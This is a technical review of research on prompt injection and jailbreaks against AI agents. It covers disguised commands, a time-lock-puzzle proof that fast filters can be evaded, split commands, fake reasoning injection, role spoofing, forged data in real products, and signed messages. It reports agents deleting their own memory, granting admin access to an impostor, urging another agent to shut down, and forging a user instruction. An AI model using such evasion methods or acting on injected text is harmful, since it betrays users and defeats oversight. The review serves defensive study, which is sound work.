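Rules in ordinary code withstand repeated attempts best. The same tool call under the same policy always gets the same answer, so p is either 0 or 1, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked call. But a call the rule wrongly allows will work every time, and trying many different calls is a good way to find one. Narisetty and colleagues use the Opus 4.5 figures to argue for such rules, saying that a model's failure probability "climbs toward certainty under repetition". The figures stop at 63%, so they support only the weaker claim that no one has established an upper limit on that probability.

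Repeated attempts also strengthen the case for containment. Willison concluded from the same figures that developers must assume a sufficiently motivated attacker will manage to trick the model. The 57.1% rate for Opus 4.6 with its safeguards on supports him, at least for agents that operate a screen. Filters and trained refusal look weaker against unlimited attempts, but much better when something else limits the number. If p is 0.1% and the attacker gets ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1%, which may be acceptable for a meeting invitation but not for staff records.

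Researchers could find out whether the hard scenarios are truly safe by testing them one at a time. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts at a single scenario without a success, and the result would apply only to the attacker they used. The newer Gray Swan benchmark stops at 15 attempts. Researchers would also need to run the tests on complete products, with the counters and bans switched on, and let the attackers practise first and open new accounts. The developers already have the other missing number, which is how many attempts real attackers make before somebody stops them.

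## Whether a gate can recognise a disguised command

When a ban or a rate limit leaves an attacker only a few attempts, each one has to count, and disguising the command may help it get through. There are three main kinds of disguise:

- Changed form: the command keeps its meaning but looks different, because the attacker has put it in an encoding, a cipher, another language or text that human readers can't see.
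- Changed meaning: the command is in plain language but poses as something harmless, such as a routine step the agent must finish before it can do the user's task.
- Division: the attacker splits the command into parts that each look harmless, and the agent carries them out one by one or puts them back together.

### Encodings and other changes of form

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared fixed disguises with attacks that reword the request. The paper is the full report of the red-team study in which most of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and, some months later, Fable 5.1. Uncensored open models wrote the attacks. An attack counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from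 a different company, rated the answer harmful.

Six templates disguised each request, for example by encoding it, enciphering it, splitting it up or wrapping it in role-play. That made 46,956 attempts per model, of which 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Rewording worked far more often:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
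| One persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (PAIR, part of the requests only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Search over many rewordings (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The gap between TAP and templates is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because a TAP attempt is a whole search with many prompts, while a template attempt is a single prompt and every request went through six templates. If the 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, templates worked on 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. TAP and PAIR, the two methods that adapt to the model's replies, produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5.

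Role-play also failed as a fixed template, even though it changes a request's meaning as well as its form. Developers can train a model on well-known templates, so a template's familiarity may matter as much as the kind of disguise. PAP rewords a request once, for instance by appealing to authority, without reading any reply. It did almost as well as TAP against Fable 5.1, so a disguise can work without adapting to the target. A newer attacking model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the higher attack success rates against it.

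These attacks were jailbreaks, so a model that decoded a request could recognise it as forbidden. A command injected to hijack an agent may look like ordinary office work even after it is decoded. The low rates for templates therefore show that encodings no longer hide forbidden content from these models, but they don't show that the models would refuse an encoded command from a stranger.

### Filters that understand less than the agent

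A model has to decode a command before it can obey it, so it has a chance to refuse, but a separate filter may never decode the command. In the spotlighting tests, only capable models could reliably read fully encoded documents, and most filters are much smaller than those models. If the agent can read an encoding that the filter can't, the filter has to either let the text through or block everything it can't read.

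Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no fast filter can close this gap for every possible model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The attacker picks two large secret primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a random number r and a large number t. The solution is:

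s = r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on, t times in a row. Using more computers doesn't help, because each step needs the previous one. The attacker knows the primes and can take a short cut:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and then s = r^e mod n

With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. The short cut gives e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, so s = 2⁴ mod 77 = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are too large for anyone to find from n.

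The attacker encrypts a command with s as the key and hides the puzzle and the encrypted command in an innocent-looking text. A language model chooses its words partly using random numbers, and the attacker replaces these with the puzzle and the encrypted command, which also look random. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, does the squarings, decrypts the command and carries it out. A filter that has time for far fewer than t squarings can't distinguish this text from a harmless one.

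The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It also requires a model that looks for such puzzles. Ball and colleagues constructed this model for the proof and describe it as contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for fast external filters, but it doesn't show how often a real filter fails. It also doesn't apply to probes that read the model's activations.

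Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. Their proof depends on outputs whose harm is hard to judge, and they point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, code can check whether an email is going outside the company, however well the attacker hid the command that caused it.

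### Commands posed as routine steps

An attacker can disguise a command's meaning without using a puzzle, because a filter can read every word and still misjudge the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

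They had four methods of attack and chose the ones most likely to work against each defence:

- Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to pick replacement tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its successes. For each case it had 32 sessions of five rounds.
- In automated search, one language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and another scores the results, with up to 800 queries to the target.
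- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

Eight of the defences went through AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results for seven of them were as follows (the attack rates are shares of scenarios, and the tasks are those completed without an attack):

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Automated search | Median queries to first success |
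|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Trained refusal did no better. The success rate of attacks on the eighth defence, the 70-billion-parameter model trained with the improved SecAlign method, rose from a reported 2% in a static test to 96%. Attacks on StruQ worked in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Two defences against jailbreaks, an optimised system prompt called RPO and a training method called Circuit Breakers, failed 98% and 100% of the time respectively. An attack on DataSentinel made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

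Many of the texts that fooled the filters presented the attacker's action as a prerequisite for the user's task, as a log entry required by a new company policy, or as a routine system check, without any order to ignore the user. Real office documents contain similar notes, so a filter strict enough to catch these texts would also block many legitimate notes. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's task masked, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Against it, the attacker made the command conditional on the user's task, so that the command had no effect in the masked run. Against DataSentinel, the attacker redefined the user's task instead of adding a second one.

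PIGuard performed best among the filters, but with it in place the agent's completion rate dropped from 74% to 39%. This is surprising because PIGuard's developers worked to reduce over-blocking, and it suggests that their test sentences didn't resemble the tool results an agent reads.

The results also depended on the agent. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 0% of the time and search succeeded 75% of the time, so a developer who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no filter. PIGuard reduced the 75% to 49%, while Prompt Guard left it unchanged.

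### People against automated search

Contestants and automated search software both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the software succeeded in 69%. However, the group was credited with a scenario if any one person succeeded, whereas the software had a single run at each. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the software. The best individual's result is therefore a closer comparison of skill with the software than the group's, but an attacker who posts a challenge online, or waits for others to share their successes, benefits from the whole group's efforts.

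The contest also measured how often single submissions succeeded, and the defences compare differently on that measure. With MELON, the success rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. If those rates held over three attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success would fall from about 30% to about 1%. This was only one scenario, though, and against one version of GPT-5 the rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. With Prompt Guard, the rate rose for five of six agents, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The rates may have risen because different people tried each version, or because the same people improved with practice.

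### How much the attackers' advantages explain

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail at all, not how much effort an attacker would need, and gave the attackers generous resources. The search software received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails a company's assistant gets no such feedback, and 46 emails in a row might attract attention. But some filters, including PIGuard, are open source, so an attacker can practise on a private copy. The study also used 2025 models as agents, and Fable 5.1's record against the stronger version of Shade suggests that the best current models would do much better.

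An attacker doesn't always need a large model to disguise a command. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a model with only four billion parameters to rewrite injected text in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. If the defence detected a version, the software had the model write a subtler one, and if the target ignored a version, it had the model write a more forceful one. Averaged over 13 sets of text tasks, simply inserting the command succeeded 27% of the time against PIGuard and 30% against Prompt Guard, and the rewriting raised those rates to 79% and 92%. The target was another four-billion-parameter model and had no tools, so these results are better evidence about the filters than about current agents.

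PIGuard hardly reduced answer quality here when there was no attack, with an average score of 0.72 compared with 0.74 for no defence. How much it reduces answer quality therefore depends heavily on the kind of text it screens.

Geng and colleagues also tested attacks that planted false facts to make a model answer questions incorrectly. These succeeded 81% of the time both with PIGuard and with no defence. Such text may contain no command, so it falls outside the strict definition of prompt injection, and a filter would have to check its facts instead of looking for commands.

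### Commands split into harmless parts

The sender of the restructuring email could also spread the theft over several messages. One might ask the assistant to save the current staff list in a project folder, another to share that folder with everyone on the project, and a third to add a new member. Each request is normal office work, so a gate that checks one message at a time cannot distinguish the theft from a real project. It can stop the theft only by blocking legitimate requests too.

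Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured the effect with 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records. A language model split each task into three to nine requests. One request might tell the agent to write a value to a file, and a later one might tell it to use whatever was in the file. Seven agents received the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, as if they came from different accounts. The requests were linked only by the changes they left in files and databases.

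Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their success rates on the harmful tasks rose from at most 2.8% when the tasks were whole to between 42.7% and 68.3% when they were split. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake with its tools.

Three filter models labelled about 97% of the separate requests as harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 agreed with each filter at least 94% of the time, so the filters were mostly right about the text they were given. A more accurate filter with the same input would not have solved the problem.

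In that study the attacker was the user. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead split commands into fragments and placed them in emails, code repositories and Slack messages that agents read for somebody else. Each attack had two fragments and a cue for the agent to combine them, all buried in long stretches of other text. Software revised the fragments and the cue based on the agent's response, with at most 129 runs per attack.

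On average across seven models, the revised attacks succeeded in 61.4% of cases, compared with 5.1% for fixed fragments and 32.8% for a similar search that kept the command in one piece. On four of the models, fragments worked 75.3% of the time with the long surrounding text and never without it, even after revision. When the fragments arrived in separate tool results, the attacks still succeeded in 47.6% of cases on average.

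GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant model, obeyed the fragments in 8.6% of cases, and in 14.8% when the surrounding text was twice as long. It never obeyed them when they came in separate tool results. Lee and colleagues didn't test any filters. A filter might be able to detect the cue, since ordinary documents rarely contain instructions to assemble scattered pieces and act on them. But an attacker who adapted to that filter could disguise the cue too.

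### Gates that follow the whole run

Checking tool calls instead of text doesn't solve the problem by itself. *STAC* (2025) describes attacks built from chains of tool calls that look harmless individually, and reports that every defence tested on three further agents left the attack success rate at 74% or more. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentSpec, which checks each call against handwritten rules, is never triggered by such attacks because each call obeys the rules. Fixed safety guidelines in the agent's prompt cut the average success rate of one set of multi-step attacks from 84% to 55%, while DART, which looks for the point at which new material turns a run towards harm, cut it to 25%.

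Rules that track data may do better than AgentSpec's. Under FIDES, the staff list would keep its label of authorised readers when the assistant copied it to the project folder. If sharing the folder counts as sending the data out, the check would block it because an outsider isn't an authorised reader. Progent doesn't track data this way, so it would need a rule against sharing any folder with outsiders.

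A language model can also monitor the whole run. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on about 6,200 simulated runs containing split requests, injections or neither. They varied how much the monitor could read and what it had to judge, and allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model as the monitor, the results were:

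| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split attacks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole run so far | The purpose of the tasks together | 95.6% | no threshold met the limit |
| The whole run so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Judging the agent's actions worked against both kinds of attack, but judging the purpose of the conversation was almost useless against injections. An injection's harmful text is present whether the agent obeys it or refuses, so the monitor has to look at the agent's response.

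Some of the attacks behind the 78.4% in the first row weren't cleanly split, so the figure may not contradict the claim that a gate can't judge a whole attack from one part. In one attack, the agent openly drafts an email to steal passwords long before the final step. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to avoid such giveaways, so those attacks would probably be harder for a monitor to detect. An attacker who spreads the requests over several accounts would also leave no single history to read.

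Timing also matters, because nobody can recall stolen data. Pramod and colleagues therefore checked whether the first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it completed the attack. The first alarm from the monitor in the last row came in that window for 94.9% of injections but only 43.3% of split attacks. Most of its other alarms came too early. An early alarm still stops the attack, but many of these responded to preparatory steps that weren't harmful in themselves.

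The 10% limit on false alarms is also very lenient, because attacks are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. The attacks in the test also did not adapt to the monitor, so it might do worse against an attacker who does.

### What a fair test of a filter requires

A fair test measures what the filter adds to the agent it protects. The tester attacks the agent with and without the filter, and counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the filter and the agent carries it out. The tester also measures false alarms and completed tasks at the same threshold. Without those figures, PIGuard's 71% would look clearly better than Prompt Guard's 94%, even though the agent completed about half as many tasks with PIGuard.

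The attackers should know how the filter works and be free to rewrite their text. They should include people, and the attacks should include plain office prose and split commands as well as encodings. The test report should state how many tries the attackers had and what feedback they received. Someone also has to read the apparent successes, because a high score doesn't always mean the defence failed. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to raise its score just by repeating a phrase. Nasr and colleagues say that even after a thorough test, a developer can claim only that nobody managed to break the defence.

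Current evidence suggests that a text filter is worth having against crude attacks but shouldn't be the main gate. Training seems to give weak protection in the open models of 2025 and much stronger protection in the best models of 2026, though Franco's results for Fable 5.1 show that a newer version can be easier to persuade. Commands disguised as plausible office notes have repeatedly succeeded, which supports the view that recognising them requires judging context, because it is often impossible to tell from the wording alone who authorised a step.

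Rules and containment are the best defences against changes of form and meaning, because a ban on sending staff records outside the company applies however the request is worded. Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were certain to fail against those designs in most of the scenarios. Split commands are harder to block with rules, because a developer has to restrict where the data may end up, however many permitted steps it takes to get there.

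## Whether an agent can tell who is speaking

If the email assistant always knew that a stranger had written the restructuring email, it wouldn't have to judge the wording, because a stranger has no authority to request staff records. Attackers therefore often disguise the source of a command as well as its content. In impersonation, text from a source with little authority poses as text from a source the agent trusts more:

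| Imitated source | Example in the stranger's email | Why the agent might act on it |
|---|---|---|
| System or developer | A passage laid out like a configuration notice | Developers outrank users |
| User | What looks like the employee's next message | The agent works for the employee |
| Colleague | The accountant's name on a stranger's account | The employee may have told the agent to help the accountant |
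| Another agent | A note that seems to come from the payroll agent | Agents often pass tasks to each other |
| Tool result | What looks like the output of a staff search | Agents treat tool results as facts |
| The model's own reasoning | Notes concluding that the records may be sent | Models act on their own conclusions |

An attacker who does this is trying to pass their text off as the employee's, not to override the instruction hierarchy. If the model mistakes the text for the employee's, it has been trained to obey it.

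### When style outweighs the role tag

Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore a command on a web page. It may identify the text as a tool result, regardless of phrasing, or it may recognise a type of attack from its training, in which case a new type may get through. To find out which, they invented an attack that plants fake reasoning, written in the style of the notes a model makes before it answers (its chain of thought). The attack should fail against any model that keeps track of sources.

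They first tried the attack as a jailbreak, using 313 harmful requests. For each request, another model wrote fake reasoning that concluded the request was allowed, and the software sent the request and the reasoning in a single user message. The targets were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the success rate averaged about 60%. It was 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and over 80% for the others. The attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2.

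In a second test, agents had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of passwords and keys. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The style of the fake reasoning affected its success far more than the quality of its argument, which hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When a language model rewrote the fake reasoning in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one two-word phrase typical of that model's reasoning lowered the success rate to 42%.

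### Measuring the role that the model registers

These results suggest that the models misidentified the attacker's text as their own reasoning, but they could instead have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore built role probes, which use a model's activations to estimate the role it has assigned to a piece of text.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe. Text with a user tag usually sounds like a user, so the probe could learn the style and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one in five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same every time, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. For a token with activations h, the probe gives each role r the probability:

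P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The weights w and b come from training, and the sum runs over the five roles. Userness is the probability for the user role, and CoTness is the probability for the reasoning role.

They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b, and changed only the tags. The average CoTness of the model's reasoning was:

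| Tags on the conversation | CoTness of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

In the last case, Userness was only 2% although every word had a user tag, so it followed the style of the text rather than the tag. Userness again followed the style when Ye and colleagues placed user messages from 200 conversations in tool tags. It stayed between 76% and 88% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The probe had learned only the traces that tags leave in the activations, so text that produces the same trace without the tag must give the rest of the model much the same signal.

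The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work, which matters because a probe can give odd results on text unlike its training data. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates that surrounded one fixed command with different text. Some templates attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some gave no source. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after they allowed for the claimed role. In 626 attempts using fake reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased.

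The position of text in a prompt also affects which role a model assigns to it. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the prompt registered as system text regardless of its tag, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5% as system text. This may explain why long system messages lose influence over a model.

The 1,000 attempts all used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, so the 2% and 70% are weak evidence of the rates for current products. Role confusion can't explain every injection. An email that merely claims the employee has given permission doesn't have to sound like the employee, and such emails have fooled agents too.

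### Markers that outsiders cannot write

Developers can already mark roles in a way that attackers can't forge. The software that prepares a prompt converts text into tokens and reserves a few special ones to mark where each message begins and ends. If an attacker types the name of a special token into an email, the software converts it into several ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always find the true role by looking back to the last real marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) proves that a network with only two layers could do this.

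Current models don't do it reliably. Edelman and colleagues inserted fake user messages into tool results, using both imitation markers and text that sounded like a user. They tested this in AgentDojo's office suite. A model may refuse some of the attacker's tasks whoever asks, so they also measured how often it did the same tasks when the real user asked:

| Model | Fake user message | Real user asked | First rate as a share of the second |
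|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and both Gemini models obeyed the fake user about as often as the real one. (The figure above 100% for Opus 5 is within the margin of error.) In a simpler test with ordinary office tasks, the attack worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

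These rates are far above the 0.2% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Gray Swan attacks pursued more harmful goals, and this attack targets the way models keep track of messages. The test also favoured the attacker by leaving the planted text unchanged. With AgentDojo's usual formatting of tool results, the attack failed against Opus 5. It worked again when the tools used JSON, a common data format that marks fields with quotation marks and braces. Opus 5 then did the attacker's tasks 27.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the real user.

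Ye and colleagues emphasise style, but Edelman and colleagues found that models also rely on structure, such as text that resembles a marker. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. When they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist fake markers, it became no better at resisting misleading content. Training it on misleading content helped slightly with a few fake markers, but not with imitations of Qwen's own. A model that scores better against one kind of impersonation may therefore only have switched to another unreliable cue.

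### Checking the registered role against the real one

The software attaches the role tags, so it always has a record of each message's true role. A role probe can therefore serve as an alarm. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as user text, the software can stop the agent before it acts.

Edelman and colleagues trained such a probe on conversations made of random tokens. It separated clean text from attacks almost perfectly, with false alarms below 1%, and did better than probes trained on examples of injections. They counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable because developers most need to catch those. They also asked the model who had written a passage, which worked until the attacker added an instruction about how to answer.

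The probe can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate a role. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe on a general collection of attacks and found it mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.71 on Qwen3.6 and 0.77 on Gemma 4. On attacks that had succeeded, the scores were 0.82 and 0.80. Their version measured resemblance to system text rather than user text, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

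### Forged facts instead of forged commands

Suppose the employee tells the assistant to handle requests about the restructuring only if they come from the personnel director. The stranger could write an email whose body imitates the end of one email and the start of another, with the director named as the sender of the second. The mail software processes this as one email from the stranger, but the model may read it as two. If it does, it sends the records to the stranger while following the employee's instruction.

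Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, described this type of attack in July. They divide what the model M reads into instructions I, trusted data T (such as a sender's address supplied by the mail server) and untrusted data U (such as the body of the email). The attacker can add text a only to U. An injected command works if the model responds as though a were an instruction:

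M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I + a, T, U)

Agent data injection works if the model responds as though a were trusted data:

M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I, T + a, U)

Tools mark quotation marks inside an email so that a program reading JSON doesn't mistake them for structure, but a language model may still make that mistake. Forged JSON worked on GPT-5.2 between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time even with various wrong characters, including dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged JSON succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases and forged web page elements in 33.3% to 100%. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors.

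Choi and colleagues also attacked products that people were using:

- In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, a product review imitated a "Read More" button but gave it the identifier of the "Buy Now" button. The agent tried to read more reviews and bought the product.
- In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a comment on a bug report carried a forged author line naming one of the project's maintainers. Told to apply the maintainer's fix, the agent chose the attacker's command.
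- In the same three coding agents, the description of a proposed code change contained a forged record of a code check. The agent took the check as done and moved to accept malicious code.

The button attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. Approval prompts didn't help much. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without naming the button, and the coding agents explained their requests using the forged facts.

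OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack works, but in July Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any fix. There were no public reports of criminals using it. An attacker must know how the agent formats its data, which is easy to learn for open-source tools and harder for cloud services.

Existing defences did poorly because they look for commands or for departures from the user's task, and this attack involves neither. Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and used GPT-5.2 as the agent:

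| Defence | Success rate of forged data |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (a model that compares actions with the user's request) | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT (plans first, then acts) | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies, normal setting | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with policies, strict setting | 0.0% |

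Injected commands succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same agent with no added defence. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 forgeries. CaMeL's normal setting failed partly because a bug removed the "untrusted" label from values the quarantined model had extracted. CaMeL's strict setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

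Random tags interfere much less with the agent's work, with 83.3% of tasks completed. The software adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name, so a forged sender field won't have the right suffix. This doesn't help when the agent processes a whole list. If the user asks for the total of all transactions, the agent may include a forged one even though its suffix is wrong.

### Borrowed names and failed identity tests

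Some impersonators only change their display name. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks probing a group of agents that had email accounts, access to a command line and accounts on Discord, a chat service. An agent called Ash refused one researcher's request for private information. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner, and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

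The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. This single case, with one agent running on the open model Kimi K2.5, doesn't give a failure rate. But the information that would have exposed the impostor was available in both channels, and Ash used it only in the first. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions. It would be safer for ordinary code to check the sender's ID against the owner's before the message reaches the model.

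Letting a model design its own identity check is risky. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chatbots that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each chatbot to write a test that only a real developer could pass. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers couldn't prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote tests, marked answers that drew largely on public technical information, and accepted the claim.

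Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets, so accepting a false identity did no direct damage here. It could do damage if an agent's software saved the model's verdict on the user's identity and used it to decide who may run a tool. Abbas and Xu therefore want identity to come only from a component outside the model.

### Signed messages

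When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and each message is a chance to impersonate someone. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents and tried 14 types of attack on it, with 50 versions of each. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one type, although their system messages told them to reject unauthorised requests. Imitating system messages worked 18% of the time in user text and 34% of the time in messages between agents. Each percentage is the highest among the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are very old.

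Paul and Nandy tested digital signatures as a remedy for these messages. The sending agent's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiving software uses a matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that message. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and changing even one letter of the message makes the check fail. No language model takes part in the check, so a convincing style doesn't help an attacker. Paul and Nandy also attached a provenance record to each message, listing the agent that wrote it, the task, and everyone who had contributed.

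With both signatures and provenance records, the average success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. Signatures alone can't explain the whole drop. In one of the four attack types in that average, an agent that an attacker has already misled sends harmful instructions to another agent, and the software would sign those as usual. That type worked 36% of the time before the measures, and at that rate the average could not have fallen below 9%. The provenance records may account for the difference, but the published results don't separate the effects of the two measures. Attacks through tool results still worked 43% of the time, because outside web pages and documents carry no signature from the system.

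Claude Fable 5.1 started a subagent with an instruction it had written in the user's name. If the user's own device were the only one able to sign user messages, the subagent's software would have exposed the forgery by finding no valid signature. The software would have to make that check itself rather than leave it to the subagent.

### What a signature does not prove

Another case from Shapira and colleagues involves a message whose sender was genuine. A researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a "security test day" on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash then emailed an agent called Flux to try to make it shut down.

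If Ash's software had signed that email, Flux's software would have found the signature valid, because Ash did send the message and nobody had altered it. But Flux could not have learned from the signature that Ash had no authority to shut Flux down, or that Ash had sent the email only because an outsider misled it.

Flux's software would need a second check for authority, such as a list of who may request which action. It should run the shutdown only if both conditions hold:

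valid(m, σ) and (sender, action) ∈ permissions

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also lists using someone else's credentials and using a permission nobody granted as separate threats. The permission check would stop Ash's email, but it would not help if Ash were allowed to shut Flux down in an emergency and the outsider had invented the emergency. A provenance record might help in that case if it showed that the request came from a document anyone outside could edit.

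For the most serious requests, the software can check identity on a separate channel. It might send a confirmation request to the owner's phone, or have the employee ring the accountant. An attacker then has to control both channels. The owner must have registered the second channel in advance, because a phone number in the suspicious email would reach the attacker. The person on the other end can still be dishonest or mistaken.

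*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes combining such measures for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Software puts trusted details about each message in a protected envelope and labels outside content as untrusted. The agents also run in sandboxes, never hold their own credentials, and can reach only approved addresses. Maiti, who works for the company and founded a security firm, matches these controls to all 11 failures that Shapira and colleagues documented. The matching is based on the controls' design, not on measurements of how often they work.

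### Trained refusal and external rules

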